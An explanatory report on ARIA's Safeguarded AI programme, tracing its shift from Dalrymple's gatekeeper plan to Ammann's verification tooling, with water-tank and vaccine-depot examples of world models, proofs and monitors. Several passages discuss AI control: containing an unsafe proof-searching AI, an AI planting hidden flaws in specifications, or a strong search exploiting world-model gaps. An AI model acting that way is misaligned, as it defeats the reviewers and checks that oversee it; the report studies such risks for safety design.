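# How ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme divides work between people and AI

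## What the programme is and how its plan changed

Safeguarded AI is a research programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds ambitious and uncertain research. The programme pays mathematicians, computer scientists and engineers to find out whether AI systems can produce code, control software and plans, along with mathematical proofs that these meet a stated safety requirement. A small trusted program checks the proofs, and people judge whether the requirement is the right one. The budget is £59m, according to the programme's home page, *Safeguarded AI*, and the work runs from mid-2024 to the end of 2027.

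ARIA dates from 2023 and was modelled on DARPA, the American defence research agency. An Act of Parliament created it and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology funds it, as Lewin reported in *Ex-DARPA director to lead UK moonshot factory ARIA* (2025). Each programme has a director, who usually serves three years with a possible extension of two, as ARIA explained in *Term-limited by design* (2026). The director defines the programme's aims, chooses the teams and can redirect them midway. Safeguarded AI has changed course substantially since it began.

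The programme's first director was David Dalrymple, a software engineer known as "davidad". In February 2024 he published its "thesis", ARIA's word for a programme's founding plan. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner and a pioneer of deep learning, joined as scientific director that summer, the German magazine t3n reported in *Nicht in den Abgrund hineinfahren*. Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, succeeded Dalrymple in spring 2026 and published a new thesis that May. The two documents, referred to here as the first thesis and the second thesis, differ on what the programme is for and how proofs are supposed to make AI safer.

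### Sampling behaviour and proving it

The programme started from a complaint about how developers test AI. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) described two standard methods. In an evaluation, testers sample a model's answers to a finite set of questions, and the developer releases the model if the share of unsafe answers stays below a threshold. In red-teaming, skilled users try to provoke the worst output they can, and the developer releases the model if they fail.

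Both methods can reveal a fault, but Dalrymple argued that they give little assurance when they find none, because users will write prompts that nobody tried and build the model into larger programs that call it repeatedly under conditions no tester foresaw. Red-teamers are ingenious, but their time is scarce and they cannot try everything. He wanted a guarantee that holds across an infinite family of plausible starting conditions, with a stated upper limit on the probability of harm.

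A finite argument can cover infinitely many cases, as it does for the following small system. A controller fills a water tank ten metres deep. Once a minute it either runs the pump, which adds one metre of water, or leaves it off. It runs the pump when the level is at 8 metres or below. Meanwhile, customers draw off an amount that nobody knows in advance.

The *world model* is a mathematical description of the surroundings in which a system will run, including what is uncertain about them. For the tank it is one equation. If x is the level now, u the inflow (1 or 0) and d the amount drawn off, the level a minute later is

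x′ = x + u − d, with d anywhere between 0 and 0.5.

The *specification* is a formal statement of which behaviour is acceptable. In this example, it requires that the level never reach 10 metres. A *proof certificate* is a record, produced with an answer, that lets a simple, trusted program called the *proof checker* confirm that the answer is correct. Here the certificate needs only one claim, that a tank that starts at 9 metres or below never rises above 9. The proof checker checks two cases. If the level is 8 or below, the pump adds at most one metre in a minute, so the level ends that minute at 9 or less. If the level is between 8 and 9, the pump is off, so the level cannot rise. A tank that starts at 9 or below therefore stays there for as long as it runs, whatever the customers do. The check is the same whether an engineer or an unreliable AI system thought of the number 9.

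Most real specifications tolerate some risk. Suppose the probability that the pump misfires, running when it should be off, is at most one in a million in any minute. A day has 1,440 minutes, so the chance of any misfire during the day is at most 0.144%. If the specification allows overflow on at most 0.2% of days, the same certificate and this multiplication prove that the tank meets it. If the limit is 0.1%, the proof fails, but the tank might still be safe enough, because the bound counts every misfire as an overflow and most misfires wouldn't cause one.

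If a storm washes rainwater into the tank, d becomes negative, which the world model ruled out, and the tank may overflow even though the proof is still valid. The *trusted base* is everything that must be right for a proof to hold in practice: the checker, the world model, the specification and the stated assumptions. The checker is the easy part. Ammann wrote in *Safeguarded AI*, the second thesis, that as proof search grows, trust depends increasingly on the specifications and the assumptions around them, and those are what people have to audit.

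*Towards guaranteed safe AI* (Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024) describes this arrangement in general terms. Its framework combines a world model, a safety specification, and a verifier that establishes, to a stated standard, that an AI system meets the specification within the model. Each part can be stronger or weaker, so "guaranteed safe AI" covers a family of approaches. Safeguarded AI is an attempt to build one of them, and it did not require strict proof everywhere. After public comments on his first draft, Dalrymple widened the machine-learning work to levels V7 to V9 on the framework's scale of verification. That range includes sound bounds as well as probability estimates that use adversarial training and are only certain to become correct in the limit.

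### The first thesis and its three strands

The first thesis centred on the *gatekeeper*, a system that lets an AI agent act only if a proof shows that its behaviour meets the specification. Dalrymple gave it three components, all built on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at the time. The first would help construct the world model and the specification. The second would search for proofs and produce certificates. The third would fine-tune or compress a powerful model into a neural network that is easier to verify.

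He divided the programme into three strands, each meant to address a different doubt. The tooling strand, then called "scaffolding", was meant to address the doubt that anyone can formally specify safety in the real world. It would produce a language and a platform that domain experts without mathematical training could use to describe a power grid or an epidemic, and a checker for AI systems to test their proofs against. The machine-learning strand was meant to show that provably safe systems could compete economically. It would train a controller, in simulation, that beat uncertified ones on performance and resilience while carrying a proven bound. The applications strand was meant to address the doubt that anyone would use such systems even if they worked, and its target was for an organisation to run one in production.

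In the first thesis, Dalrymple also hoped that a demonstration on, say, an electricity grid would help persuade rivals in AI to accept gatekeepers everywhere. He modelled the main players as choosing whether to commit to using superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees. In the model, their choice depends on how many years of research they think the safe route needs and what share of unconstrained AI's profit they think it would yield along the way. He put current opinion at 30 years and 3%, where no player wants to cooperate. A successful programme would shift opinion to 13 years and 6%, and cooperation would then be each player's best choice as long as the others cooperated too. The numbers are his own guesses, and he called the model simplified.

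ARIA funded theory first. Its *Safeguarded AI* list of funded projects has 22 theory teams under tooling, which are to write together a dissertation-length definition of languages for world models, specifications, controllers and certificates. By April 2025 ARIA had also chosen nine application teams, including two at Oxford working on business processes and on power grids, as the University of Oxford announced in *Oxford researchers awarted ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

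ARIA planned to give £18m, nearly a third of the programme's budget, to one non-profit organisation with strong governance and security for the machine-learning strand. Dalrymple expected much of its research to stay unpublished by default. ARIA first offered up to five teams three and a half months of support to write full proposals, according to its *Safeguarded AI* funding page. It issued the call for the main award in the summer of 2025. DevelopmentAid's *Safeguarded AI Programme* (2025), a listing dated 27 June, describes a search for a single founding team or entity.

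### The change of course

ARIA never made that award. Dalrymple explained why in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview ARIA published on 28 November 2025. He said every frontier model of the previous twelve months had been more capable than he had expected. Measurements by METR, a non-profit that estimates the length of tasks AI systems can complete, had also exceeded his expectations for four or five models in a row. He now expected AI systems to soon gain many of the skills the programme needed without ARIA paying for them, and he thought it more likely than not that he would not pick a winner.

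Dalrymple said he had not realised he could stop so close to the application deadline. ARIA's chief technology officer suggested it, and Ilan Gur, then chief executive, agreed. The £18m went to tooling instead. Dalrymple also saw a way for the tools to improve the models. AI companies need hard tasks to train on, and a proof checker gives a training signal that is difficult to cheat, because a program has to be correct in all cases, not just the ones a test includes.

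The reasoning holds better for some of the cancelled work than for the rest. A model that improves at programming plausibly improves at writing proofs too, and if it doesn't, the checker will reject its faulty proofs. But the METR graph that ARIA printed with the interview tracks software research and development, so it is little evidence of whether a model can describe a power grid faithfully. Neural networks also don't become easier to verify just because they grow more capable. Somebody has to do that engineering, though AI agents may in time do it. For now, the second thesis requires the tools to be able to describe and certify neural networks, but no strand has the specific task of training the networks to be verifiable.

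The applications strand changed next. Early in 2026 ARIA dropped the planned second phase of projects on cyber-physical systems, in which software steers physical or operational processes. The nine existing teams could finish their first phase, and a few might receive extensions. The strand had set out to show a way of deploying AI that carried far less risk than open access through a general-purpose chat service. ARIA explained that this made sense while the most dangerous models might still be kept from general release, but that rapid progress had been "falsifying" that hypothesis. A gatekeeper can protect the grid from the AI agent it checks, but not from an attacker using an equally capable model without a gatekeeper.

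Dalrymple's public comments had become gloomier by then. In January 2026 he told the *Guardian*, in remarks that Mint carried in *‘We will be outcompeted’*, that the science needed to make advanced AI reliable was unlikely to arrive in time under economic pressure. He thought the next best thing was to control and limit the damage.

Kathleen Fisher became ARIA's chief executive in February. She had led HACMS, a DARPA programme that showed a decade earlier that formally verified software could withstand determined attackers. Dalrymple had already cited HACMS as a precedent for using AI to do the same faster and more cheaply. By the end of April, he had handed Safeguarded AI over to Ammann after almost three years in charge and become its technical advisor.

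### The second thesis

Ammann gave two reasons for the new plan: AI had progressed faster than the first thesis assumed, and timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme would work on making society more resilient instead. She offered no evidence in the thesis for the second judgment. That judgment removes the step that Dalrymple's game-theoretic argument depended on. Under the second thesis, each verified component is worth having on its own, even if no rival laboratory or government adopts the method.

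Ammann also starts from a different problem than Dalrymple, who worried about an autonomous agent acting in the world. She begins with the volume of what AI agents write, citing an experiment by the research group Epoch AI in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit. Human engineers would need an estimated 2 to 17 weeks to do the same work. Nobody can review code at that rate by reading it. Under the second thesis, the things that AI produces, above all software and hardware, would therefore come with proofs before people rely on them. Control systems that act on their own are still a possible application, but a later and harder one.

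Ammann divides the tooling strand into four parts: theory, infrastructure for storing and checking proofs, ways for people and AI to write and review formal documents together, and the social question of whose preferences a specification should reflect. The applications strand begins with cybersecurity, where the need is urgent and HACMS had set a precedent. ARIA is now backing eight such projects with £22m.

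ARIA renumbered its "technical areas", so the labels in older documents can be confusing. TA1 has always been tooling. TA2 was machine learning until ARIA cancelled that strand. Since May 2026, TA2 has been applications, which used to be TA3.

Ammann presents some of the second thesis as provisional. She writes that the approach does not require blind trust in AI agents, but that how much they can contribute still depends on how reliable and well aligned they are. She lists whether frontier models will stay reasonably steerable through 2030 as an open question. She also leaves open whether progress will justify another call for applications in 2027, the programme's last year.

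Since then ARIA has moved the programme from its "Mathematics for Safe AI" area to "Trust Everything, Everywhere". In September 2026 it opened a rolling call for more cybersecurity teams, with the first decisions due on 30 November. The leadership may have changed again. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page still listed Ammann as Programme Director on 15 October 2026, but by 23 November the team list no longer included her or any other Programme Director, without explanation. Dalrymple was still listed as technical advisor.

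## Which tasks go to people and which to AI

In the first thesis, Dalrymple divided the work so that AI systems help with nearly every task, people approve whatever describes the world or defines harm, and a program checks the proofs. The certificate for the water tank could come from anyone, because the proof checker would catch a mistake in it. The equation for the tank needs a more trustworthy source, because a proof checker can't verify that customers draw off at most half a metre a minute.

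### From a frontier model to a proven system

Dalrymple's diagram of the workflow begins with a single frontier model, which developers copy and fine-tune for several jobs. One copy joins a group of people deliberating over risks and benefits, and turns their conclusions into draft changes to the specification. Another drafts changes to the world model in dialogue with trusted experts, and others draft them from scientific papers and from data. Each proposed change, called a *patch*, goes into a version control system, which keeps a history of changes and holds new ones for review, and people audit every patch.

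The accepted patches add up to the full specification. They fix how the surroundings behave, what counts as unsafe, the set I of conditions under which the system has to be safe, and the highest acceptable probability of harm, p. A training loop turns yet another copy of the frontier model into the autonomous system that somebody wants to use, such as a grid controller, and favours versions that are easy to verify. An AI system then searches for a proof that

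P(the system behaves unsafely under C) ≤ p, for every condition C in I.

The search produces a certificate, and a formally verified proof checker accepts or rejects it. Developers deploy the system only if the checker accepts the certificate. If an attempt fails, the software can return a counterexample for use in the training loop. Everything in the inequality except the system itself comes from patches that people have audited.

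The tank example shows how a patch to the world model can leave people with further decisions. Suppose a fine-tuned model reads the local weather records and proposes that rain can raise the level by up to 0.1 metres a minute, so that d now runs from −0.1 to 0.5. An engineer who has seen the site in a storm approves the patch. The old certificate now fails, because a tank at 9 metres with its pump off reaches 10 after ten minutes of steady rain if nobody draws any water. A better proof won't help because the claim is now false, and a better controller won't help because the pump can only add water. Somebody has to fit a drain, find good grounds for ruling out such long storms, or accept some probability of overflow. AI can suggest any of these, but each changes the tank, the world model or the specification, so people have to decide.

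The diagram goes straight from an accepted proof to deployment, but in the text Dalrymple put another human decision between them. Groups of stakeholders would make a "go/no-go" decision about each deployment, release or publication, using the proven bounds to judge whether the expected benefits exceed the risks. In a later revision of the thesis, Dalrymple moved the design of this process from the machine-learning strand to the tooling strand, where two to four social-science teams would work on it. By April 2025, ARIA also wanted those teams to red-team the go/no-go process of the planned machine-learning organisation, which suggests that the organisation itself would have decided what to release. ARIA cancelled the award before anyone had to settle whether the stakeholders or the organisation would have the final say.

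The table gives the roles as Dalrymple and ARIA described them before the change of course.

| Task | Who proposes | Who checks | Who has the last word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the specification | Stakeholders, with a roughly human-level AI assistant | People, patch by patch | Stakeholders, by collective deliberation |
| Building the world model | Domain experts and roughly human-level AI assistants | People, patch by patch | The human auditors |
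| Training the controller | An AI training loop | AI proof search, then the proof checker | The proof checker |
| Finding a proof | AI, possibly far beyond human ability | The proof checker | The proof checker |
| Deciding to deploy | The application team | Stakeholders, using the proven bounds | Stakeholders, in a go/no-go decision |
| Choosing each action in operation | The deployed controller | A fast verifier, in some designs | The verifier, which can switch to a backup controller |
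| Noticing that the world no longer fits the model | Monitoring software | People, through an interface | Not specified |

People have little to do from second to second once a system is running. In one design that Dalrymple cited, a verifier checks each action just before the controller takes it, to confirm that a backup controller could still return the system to safety afterwards. If the verifier can't confirm this in time, the backup takes over. But the safety guarantee depends on the same world model, so it offers no proven protection against a storm that the model ruled out. For such cases, Dalrymple wanted software to compare incoming data with the model and flag anomalies. He did not say who must respond to an alarm, or how fast.

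### Why the author has a ceiling and the prover has none

In the diagram, Dalrymple labels the AI that drafts world models and specifications as "limited to roughly human-level" in scale, and the AI that trains controllers and searches for proofs as "potentially strongly superhuman".

A proof treats the world model as ground truth, so Dalrymple held that teams of people must audit the model and that the modelling language must be one people can read. The need for this audit limits how capable the AI that helps write the model can be. He envisaged AI "copilots" of human or near-human ability working under domain experts. An expert can follow and challenge a draft by an AI of similar ability, but a far more capable AI could leave a flaw, by accident or on purpose, that the expert has no chance of finding.

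An AI that searches for proofs needs no such limit, because nobody has to follow its reasoning. A brilliant but dishonest AI is no more likely to get a false proof past the checker than one that is bad at mathematics. Dalrymple could therefore leave the hardest work to systems that nobody understands or trusts.

A checker does not make it safe to run such a system, however, because it controls only which proofs people accept, not what else the AI does while it searches. In its April 2025 call, ARIA described the searcher as a highly advanced AI that was unsafe to deploy directly and that its operators would have to contain securely. The call for the main award, two months later, described a "secure production facility" in which frontier AI stays contained while it makes narrower products with guarantees. ARIA also wanted certificates to show that a solution was unique as well as correct.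 It gave no reason in the April call, but if only one solution were acceptable, the contained AI could not choose a different one to serve some other purpose.

The ceiling on the AI's ability would have been awkward to maintain. Dalrymple gave no test for "roughly human-level", and a model can be better than any engineer at algebra but worse than a junior one at predicting how a substation behaves. Since every copy came from the same frontier model, someone would have had to keep an older or smaller model for drafting as the newest ones improved. The ceiling also wouldn't have limited volume, since an AI no cleverer than its reviewer could still write patches much faster than the reviewer could read them. ARIA already expected the AI's share of the work to grow. Its *Request for Expressions of Interest* (2024) states an aim to "increasingly assist and automate" the formalising of human knowledge.

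### The Open Agency Architecture

The arrangement is older than the programme. Dalrymple, writing as davidad, proposed separating three activities in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*: learning a world model and finding out what people want, using that model and those wants to plan, and acting in real time. He posted the draft on the discussion forum LessWrong on 20 December 2022, according to the forum's page *Open Agency Architecture*. LessWrong credits the architecture to several people, including Eric Drexler, a researcher at Oxford.

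Drexler argued against merging planning, decision-making, task performance, reporting and auditing into one opaque process. He also warned that separating these roles need not mean assigning them to systems of different ability. The architecture describes the roles and how they relate but leaves open which systems fill them, so the same powerful model could fill every role. Dalrymple's ceiling in the first thesis was therefore a restriction that the general idea did not require.

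The 2022 post already contained most parts of the later workflow. AI "modellers" would write the formal descriptions, leaving people to do something like code review and comment in plain language. AI "elicitors" would help people express what they want in the same formal language. Some of these services would also look for problems. A modeller would generate sequences of events that the current model allows but that people would find very surprising, and an elicitor would generate outcomes that meet the current requirements but that people would hate. Version control would record who had reviewed each piece, where reviewers deferred to one another and where they agreed to disagree.

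The post also gives the clearest reason for treating world models and controllers differently. Davidad wanted people to understand whatever an AI learns about the world before that knowledge has large effects. They would discard any part of the learned model they could not understand and plan with the rest. He thought this was feasible for world models but not for controllers, and gave Go as an example. The rules of Go are a simple and complete world model, but the best way to play is far beyond what people understand. Controllers therefore need a formal proof in place of human understanding.

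Capping the modellers' capability works only if they can do the modelling without superhuman insight. One commenter doubted they could, arguing that the hard part of alignment was building a system that gains understanding people don't already have, and that this would presumably happen during world modelling. Someone replied in the thread that modelling would mostly consolidate science people already understand, and that the much-faster-than-human ingenuity would be needed for engineering, which happens in the planning step.

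Dalrymple chose the programme's applications to suit that answer. A suitable area had to be "known in principle", meaning that scientists broadly agree on how it works and can measure it, and that it is difficult because it has many interacting parts. A human-level assistant can be useful there, and auditors can check its drafts against established science. The argument is weaker for scientific modelling in fields such as ecology and macroeconomics, which Ammann lists as a later frontier, because the causes are uncertain. She suggests that verification there may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness. Reviewers could then confirm that a model doesn't contradict itself, but they might still not know whether it is true.

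Another commenter warned that a superhuman AI able to find a working plan is also "putting adversarial pressure on your theorem". A weak search will probably miss a gap in the world model, but a strong one may find a controller that satisfies the proof by exploiting it, and the checker will accept that controller. A more powerful search therefore needs a better human audit. Davidad hoped to reduce the danger by using ranges of possibilities in the world model instead of best guesses, so that a proof has to hold for all of them. The tank's world model already does this with d, but it still omits rain.

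Davidad expected that if any of the plan's main assumptions failed, people would find out before deployment, and the project would fail without causing a catastrophe. That is plausible if nobody can write an adequate world model or if the proof search finds nothing. It is much less plausible if the auditors understand a model but wrongly believe it is accurate, because then the proof succeeds and nothing looks wrong.

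### From assistants to fleets of agents

In the second thesis, Ammann moves from copilots to fleets of AI agents, and wants tools that let them write formal models, specifications and proofs in parallel, at a scale orders of magnitude beyond earlier work. Each agent works on its own copy of the shared database and merges its results later. The database can reject a new entry that lacks an accepted proof, and it keeps failed attempts as a record of how the work developed. Ammann expects AI agents to be the heaviest users of the new languages, whereas Dalrymple started from the needs of domain experts who were not mathematicians.

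She states no limit on how capable the agents may be, including those that help to write world models and specifications, and she doesn't explain why the old limit was dropped. ARIA's decision to stop funding its own machine learning may be part of the reason. The cancelled organisation would have chosen and fine-tuned the modelling assistants, so it could have limited their capability. The programme now publishes open-source tools for whatever frontier model comes next, and it has no obvious way to limit what those models can do.

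People still have to audit what the proofs take for granted, since trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", as Ammann puts it. This matches Dalrymple's plan, but Ammann does not repeat its requirement that people audit every patch. She wants an interface that shows people the decisions they need to make, directs their attention to where it matters most, and keeps everything else legible enough to inspect. If this works, a small team could steer and audit a much larger fleet. But the team would rely on software to choose what they read, and could miss bad patches that Dalrymple's auditors would at least see.

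People also step back from operations. Ammann wants AI to work in domains that today require a human in the loop at every step, and ARIA's programme page describes success similarly. This partly continues earlier plans, since the 2022 post already kept people out of the innermost loops of real-time action and the controllers in the first thesis were autonomous. The second thesis extends the idea to research and engineering, where the first had people reading each proposed change. Dalrymple had moved in this direction by November 2025, when he told ARIA that the toolkit should allow high-quality human oversight of long projects that AI carries out on its own. He also wanted AI systems to be able to extend the toolkit, so they may build some of the tools that people use to oversee them.

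The decision to deploy also becomes more dispersed. The second thesis has no equivalent of the single go/no-go gate. Ammann writes instead about institutions that have to decide whether to rely on someone else's proof, such as a regulator reviewing a vendor's safety case. They need good reason to believe that the proof is about the system in front of them. Her social-science strand is meant to work out how they could get that assurance and how the people affected could contest a decision.

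Because Ammann leaves open how much this depends on aligned and reliable AI, ARIA is monitoring whether alignment methods keep working across large advances in capability or a change of AI paradigm. The dependence varies by task. An unreliable proof searcher wastes computing time, because the checker rejects its bad certificates. Unreliability in writing specifications is more serious, because a formally perfect proof may then establish the wrong thing, which can make the guarantee meaningless. In 2022 davidad argued that formal checking could rule out misaligned behaviour whatever its cause, but he added that this holds relative to the specification. The ceiling used to offer some protection against faulty specifications.

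### Reviewers weaker than the authors they review

The most serious objection to this division of labour is that reviewers' approval may mean little if an AI writes a specification subtler than anything they could have written. Dalrymple anticipated a version of this objection in the questions and answers he posted under the 2022 draft. He conceded that people are bad at evaluating formal statements, even ones only a few hundred lines long.

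He was hopeful for three reasons. First, the best formal descriptions might be surprisingly compact. Second, code review already works at enormous scale. By his account, at least three people had reviewed each of several billion lines of code at Google. Third, AI assistants could help the reviewers, although he urged great care, because language models often produce false statements and reading their explanations cannot replace understanding the formal text.

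The Google comparison is only partly reassuring. Google's reviewers were reading code by colleagues of roughly their own ability, and the company could test the code, run it and fix what broke. A specification for a power grid has to be right about rare disasters before they happen. The comparison supports the original plan, in which a person reads each patch by a human-level author, but it provides little evidence about a fleet of stronger authors. Asked whether people should have to vet every change to a world model, Dalrymple replied that he would prefer AI systems trustworthy enough to make this unnecessary, but feared that nobody would build them in time.

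ARIA wants to give reviewers better tools. In its February 2025 call for interfaces, it asked for tools that help people draft, audit and edit models, revise them after a counterexample, and check proven guarantees and simulated runs for anything odd. It expected AI assistants to help with reviewing as well as writing. Ammann also suggests tools that look for edge cases and hidden assumptions in a specification. She presents this as a research goal, and experiments would be needed to show whether such tools make reviewers good enough.

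The idea behind this answer is sound, because finding a flaw is often much harder than recognising one. If an assistant shows the tank overflowing after ten minutes of rain, an engineer who would never have thought of rain can see the problem at once, without having to trust the assistant. But if the assistant reports no problems, the engineer can't tell whether it searched well, searched badly or kept something back.

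## Building the world model

Suppose a depot holds 500 doses of a vaccine when it orders more. Clinics ask for at most 100 doses a day, and deliveries arrive within four days of being ordered. The specification requires the depot to meet all demand. The clinics can take at most 400 doses in four days, so at least 100 remain when the lorry arrives, and a proof checker can confirm this. If a strike delays the lorry so that it takes six days, the clinics may ask for 600 doses, leaving the depot 100 short. The proof is still valid, because it only covered deliveries that take four days or less.

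Avoiding such errors depends on how people and AI systems build the model. The tasks that Dalrymple listed in the first thesis have a natural order, although neither thesis sets out a numbered procedure. A team chooses what to represent, extracts parameters from data and papers, proposes a structure and fits it to observations. It then audits the result, merges it with the rest of the model and revises it when it turns out not to match the world.

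### From delivery records to an approved model

A mathematical model needs a *state*, here the number of doses in stock and the age of any open order, and *dynamics*, the rules by which the state changes. Somebody has to decide what belongs in the state. Dalrymple wanted models to cover every causal pathway by which an AI system might do harm in its job, with domain experts supervising the AI assistants that help build them. An assistant might suggest that a broken refrigerator could ruin the stock, but the depot's manager knows whether the backup generator works.

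AI does more of the work of extracting parameters. Dalrymple wanted fine-tuned models to read physical quantities from spreadsheets, engineering drawings and images of charts, and to propose corrections that make the data consistent and plausible. An expert needs to check these corrections closely. If the delivery log records one delivery as taking 40 days and hundreds as taking two or three, an assistant may reasonably suggest that the clerk meant 4. But if the delivery did take 40 days, the correction deletes the only record showing that the four-day limit is wrong.

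AI would also propose the model's structure. It could combine existing kinds of probabilistic model and fill them with the extracted data, take equations from scientific papers, or conjecture a model from data alone. The choice of structure can matter more than any single number. Suppose each of two suppliers is late with 2% of its deliveries, and a depot runs out only if both are late at once. If the delays are independent, that happens 0.04% of the time. If both suppliers use the same port and a strike there stops both, it can happen 2% of the time. A short run of records with no late deliveries fits both structures equally well, but a logistics manager may already know about the port.

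Dalrymple expected AI systems to help fit the model too, by estimating unknown quantities from measurements of the running system and updating the estimates as more data arrived. He assigned much of the work of comparing the model with reality to the application teams. In their first phase, they were to start gathering datasets and design tests of how well predictive models perform.

When a draft is ready, AI assistants and people would discuss its components in structured threads, much as programmers do in code review. Dalrymple allowed that AI systems might also discuss them with each other, but people would still audit every patch. *Large Language Models for Agent-Based Modelling* (2025), a guide to using AI in simulations of many interacting individuals, recommends a similar division of work. Language models can outline the individuals and suggest mechanisms for their behaviour, while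 modellers check these mechanisms against the literature and with experts and stakeholders. The guide warns that language models may oversimplify complex dynamics.

Merging can produce errors that no single patch contains. One patch raises the longest delivery time from four days to five. The depot can still meet demand, because five days at 100 doses is exactly 500. Another patch, from someone who knows the clinics, raises the highest daily demand to 120 doses. This also works on its own, because four days at 120 doses is 480. Together the patches allow demand of 600, and the depot runs out. A text-based version control system would report no conflict, since the two people edited different lines. Ammann wants the programme's database to check such constraints at every merge and identify the one that fails. People would then have to find more stock or decide which estimate was too cautious.

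### When the lorry is late

Dalrymple wanted software called a *run-time monitor* to compare incoming data with the world model, concentrating on the facts about the surroundings that the safety proof relies on. At the depot, it would track how long each order has been open and raise an alarm as soon as day 4 passed without a delivery. The depot would then have at least 100 doses left, enough for day 5, but a shortage could begin on day 6, so somebody would have one day to respond.

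Software can take some of the necessary steps. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025), which Ammann published before taking over the programme, describes a system that falls back on a more conservative policy when observations no longer match the model. The depot's software could halve the daily allocation to 50 doses, so that the remaining 100 would last until the lorry arrived at the end of day 6. But clinics would get fewer doses than they asked for, and whoever writes the specification has to decide whether that is acceptable. Borrowing stock from a hospital or hiring another lorry probably needs a duty manager's authority. Less urgently, the people who maintain the model have to decide whether to raise the delivery limit to six days, which means keeping 600 doses in stock, or to treat a strike as a separate situation with its own rules.

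The alarm is useful here because the depot had doses to spare. With a starting stock of 400, the proof would still succeed, but the shelves might already be empty when the alarm sounded. A designer therefore has to allow time for people to respond, which the original specification didn't require. If the journey takes two days, a lorry that hasn't left by the end of day 2 can't arrive by day 4, so the monitor can raise the alarm two days sooner. This requires a model that includes the journey as well as the arrival.

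A monitor also depends on what people have chosen to measure. If the refrigerator fails and the doses spoil, the stock count is still 500. Without a temperature reading, the monitor has nothing to compare with the model, and the staff may learn of the problem from a clinic.

### A language for experts and provers

The depot's model fits into a few sentences of English. Anyone can audit them, but a program cannot use them to check a proof. A neural network trained on the depot's records might predict stock levels better, but nobody could find the four-day assumption by inspecting it. Dalrymple therefore required a modelling language that was "both human-understandable and amenable to formal methods".

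Dalrymple did not want its designers to decide in advance what it could describe. An *ontology* is a list of the kinds of things in some part of the world, such as doses, lorries and clinics, and the possible relations between them. A *meta-ontology* is a framework in which people can write many such descriptions. His examples were differential equations and the Semantic Web, a set of standards for describing things and their relations online. He drew on an essay by the AI researcher Rich Sutton. *The Bitter Lesson* argues that people should give AI systems general methods for capturing the world's endless complexity instead of building that complexity in by hand. With a meta-ontology, a depot manager and a grid engineer could each define what they need in a shared language.

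In its April 2024 call for theory projects, ARIA listed the kinds of model the language should cover. They include differential equations for continuous change, Petri nets for items that move between places, and Markov processes, in which the next state is random and depends only on the current one. They also include hybrid systems, which combine continuous change with sudden switches, such as the water tank's pump turning on or off.

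ARIA also wanted people to be able to join models of different kinds. A model of the depot might have a normal mode and a strike mode, with rules for moving between them. It might run beside a model of the road network, and the two would need to have the same arrival time for each lorry. Or an epidemic model might supply the daily demand for doses. In Dalrymple's wider version, a lockdown in an epidemic model would change demand in a model of the electricity grid. At its most ambitious, ARIA imagined combining models of every process critical to protecting humanity from catastrophe.

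The language should also let people prove how two models are related. A simple model is a *sound abstraction* of a detailed one if the simple model allows everything that can happen in the detailed one. An expert could then audit a one-page model of the depot, and a proof about that model would also hold for a version with every lorry and shelf. ARIA also wanted a change to one component to require only a small change to the proof certificate.

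#### Two kinds of uncertainty

In the depot's model, a delivery takes at most four days. This limit expresses *Knightian uncertainty*, named after the economist Frank Knight, in which the modeller gives a range of possibilities without saying how likely each one is. The tank's model treats the water that customers draw off in the same way. For *Bayesian uncertainty*, the modeller assigns probabilities and revises them as evidence arrives. If the records suggest that 98% of deliveries take four days or less, the team can calculate the risk of a shortage, but the accuracy of the result depends on the accuracy of the 98% estimate.

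ARIA wanted to combine the two, following the computer scientist Jeannette Wing's suggestion that a model should describe a class of probability distributions. The proof would have to limit the probability of harm for every distribution in the class. ARIA called *credal sets* an elegant starting point. A credal set is a convex set of probability distributions, so it also contains every mixture of its members.

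The 500 doses last at least five days, so the depot can run short only if a delivery takes longer than that. Suppose the team is confident that the probability of such a delay is between 1% and 3%. A valid proof has to use 3%. If the specification allows a shortage on at most 2% of orders, the proof fails, even though the true figure may be 1%. More records might narrow the range. The team could also narrow it by assuming 1% without good evidence, and the checker could not detect that the assumption was unsupported.

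#### The theory projects

ARIA started with theory because most of Dalrymple's plan depended on whether such a language was possible. It offered up to £3.5m for the first year and expected to make 10 to 16 awards. ARIA lists 22 projects, which take different approaches. Ohad Kammar at the University of Edinburgh leads a team working on the core representation. Amar Hadzihasanovic in Tallinn works on Petri nets, and Fernando Rosas at the University of Sussex works on world models that connect several levels of detail.

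Many of the teams use category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how structures relate and combine. Ammann calls this the programme's bet. Graphs, Petri nets, computer programs and electronic circuits can be drawn as diagrams of objects connected under specific rules, so one mathematical foundation might work for all of them. David Jaz Myers of Topos Research UK leads a project on one version, double categorical systems theory. *Nondeterministic Behaviours in Double Categorical Systems Theory* (2025), which acknowledges Myers and cites the first thesis, deals with systems whose next state the model does not fully determine. The depot is one such system, because tomorrow's stock depends on demand, and the model only sets limits on demand.

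A depot manager could not audit this mathematics directly. ARIA recognised the difficulty and invited makers of videos and interactive tutorials to apply for funding alongside the mathematicians. Its theory call and the second thesis both compare the goal to the relational model, the theory of databases that Edgar Codd published in 1970. Most people who query a database have never read Codd, because SQL lets them write queries without knowing the theory. An expert auditing a world model might likewise never see the category theory. But a misunderstanding has worse consequences here than in most database queries, because the proof assumes the model is true.

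### What language models have built so far

Frochte and Schmidt (2026), in *LLM Agents as Suppliers of Physical System Models*, tested much of the modelling procedure on physical devices. They gave AI agents a description of each device and measurements of its behaviour, and asked for a model in Modelica, a standard language for describing physical systems. The agents had to assemble the model from library components such as springs, coils and masses, write a program to fit it to the data, and decide when the model was good enough. The test systems were three small textbook systems, a simulated battery-driven drive train and a real switching magnet. They tested sixteen language models, each running in one of three standard coding tools.

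Two of the sixteen models, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, solved the first four tasks in every repetition. Almost half of the models never reduced their error to the level of the measurement noise.

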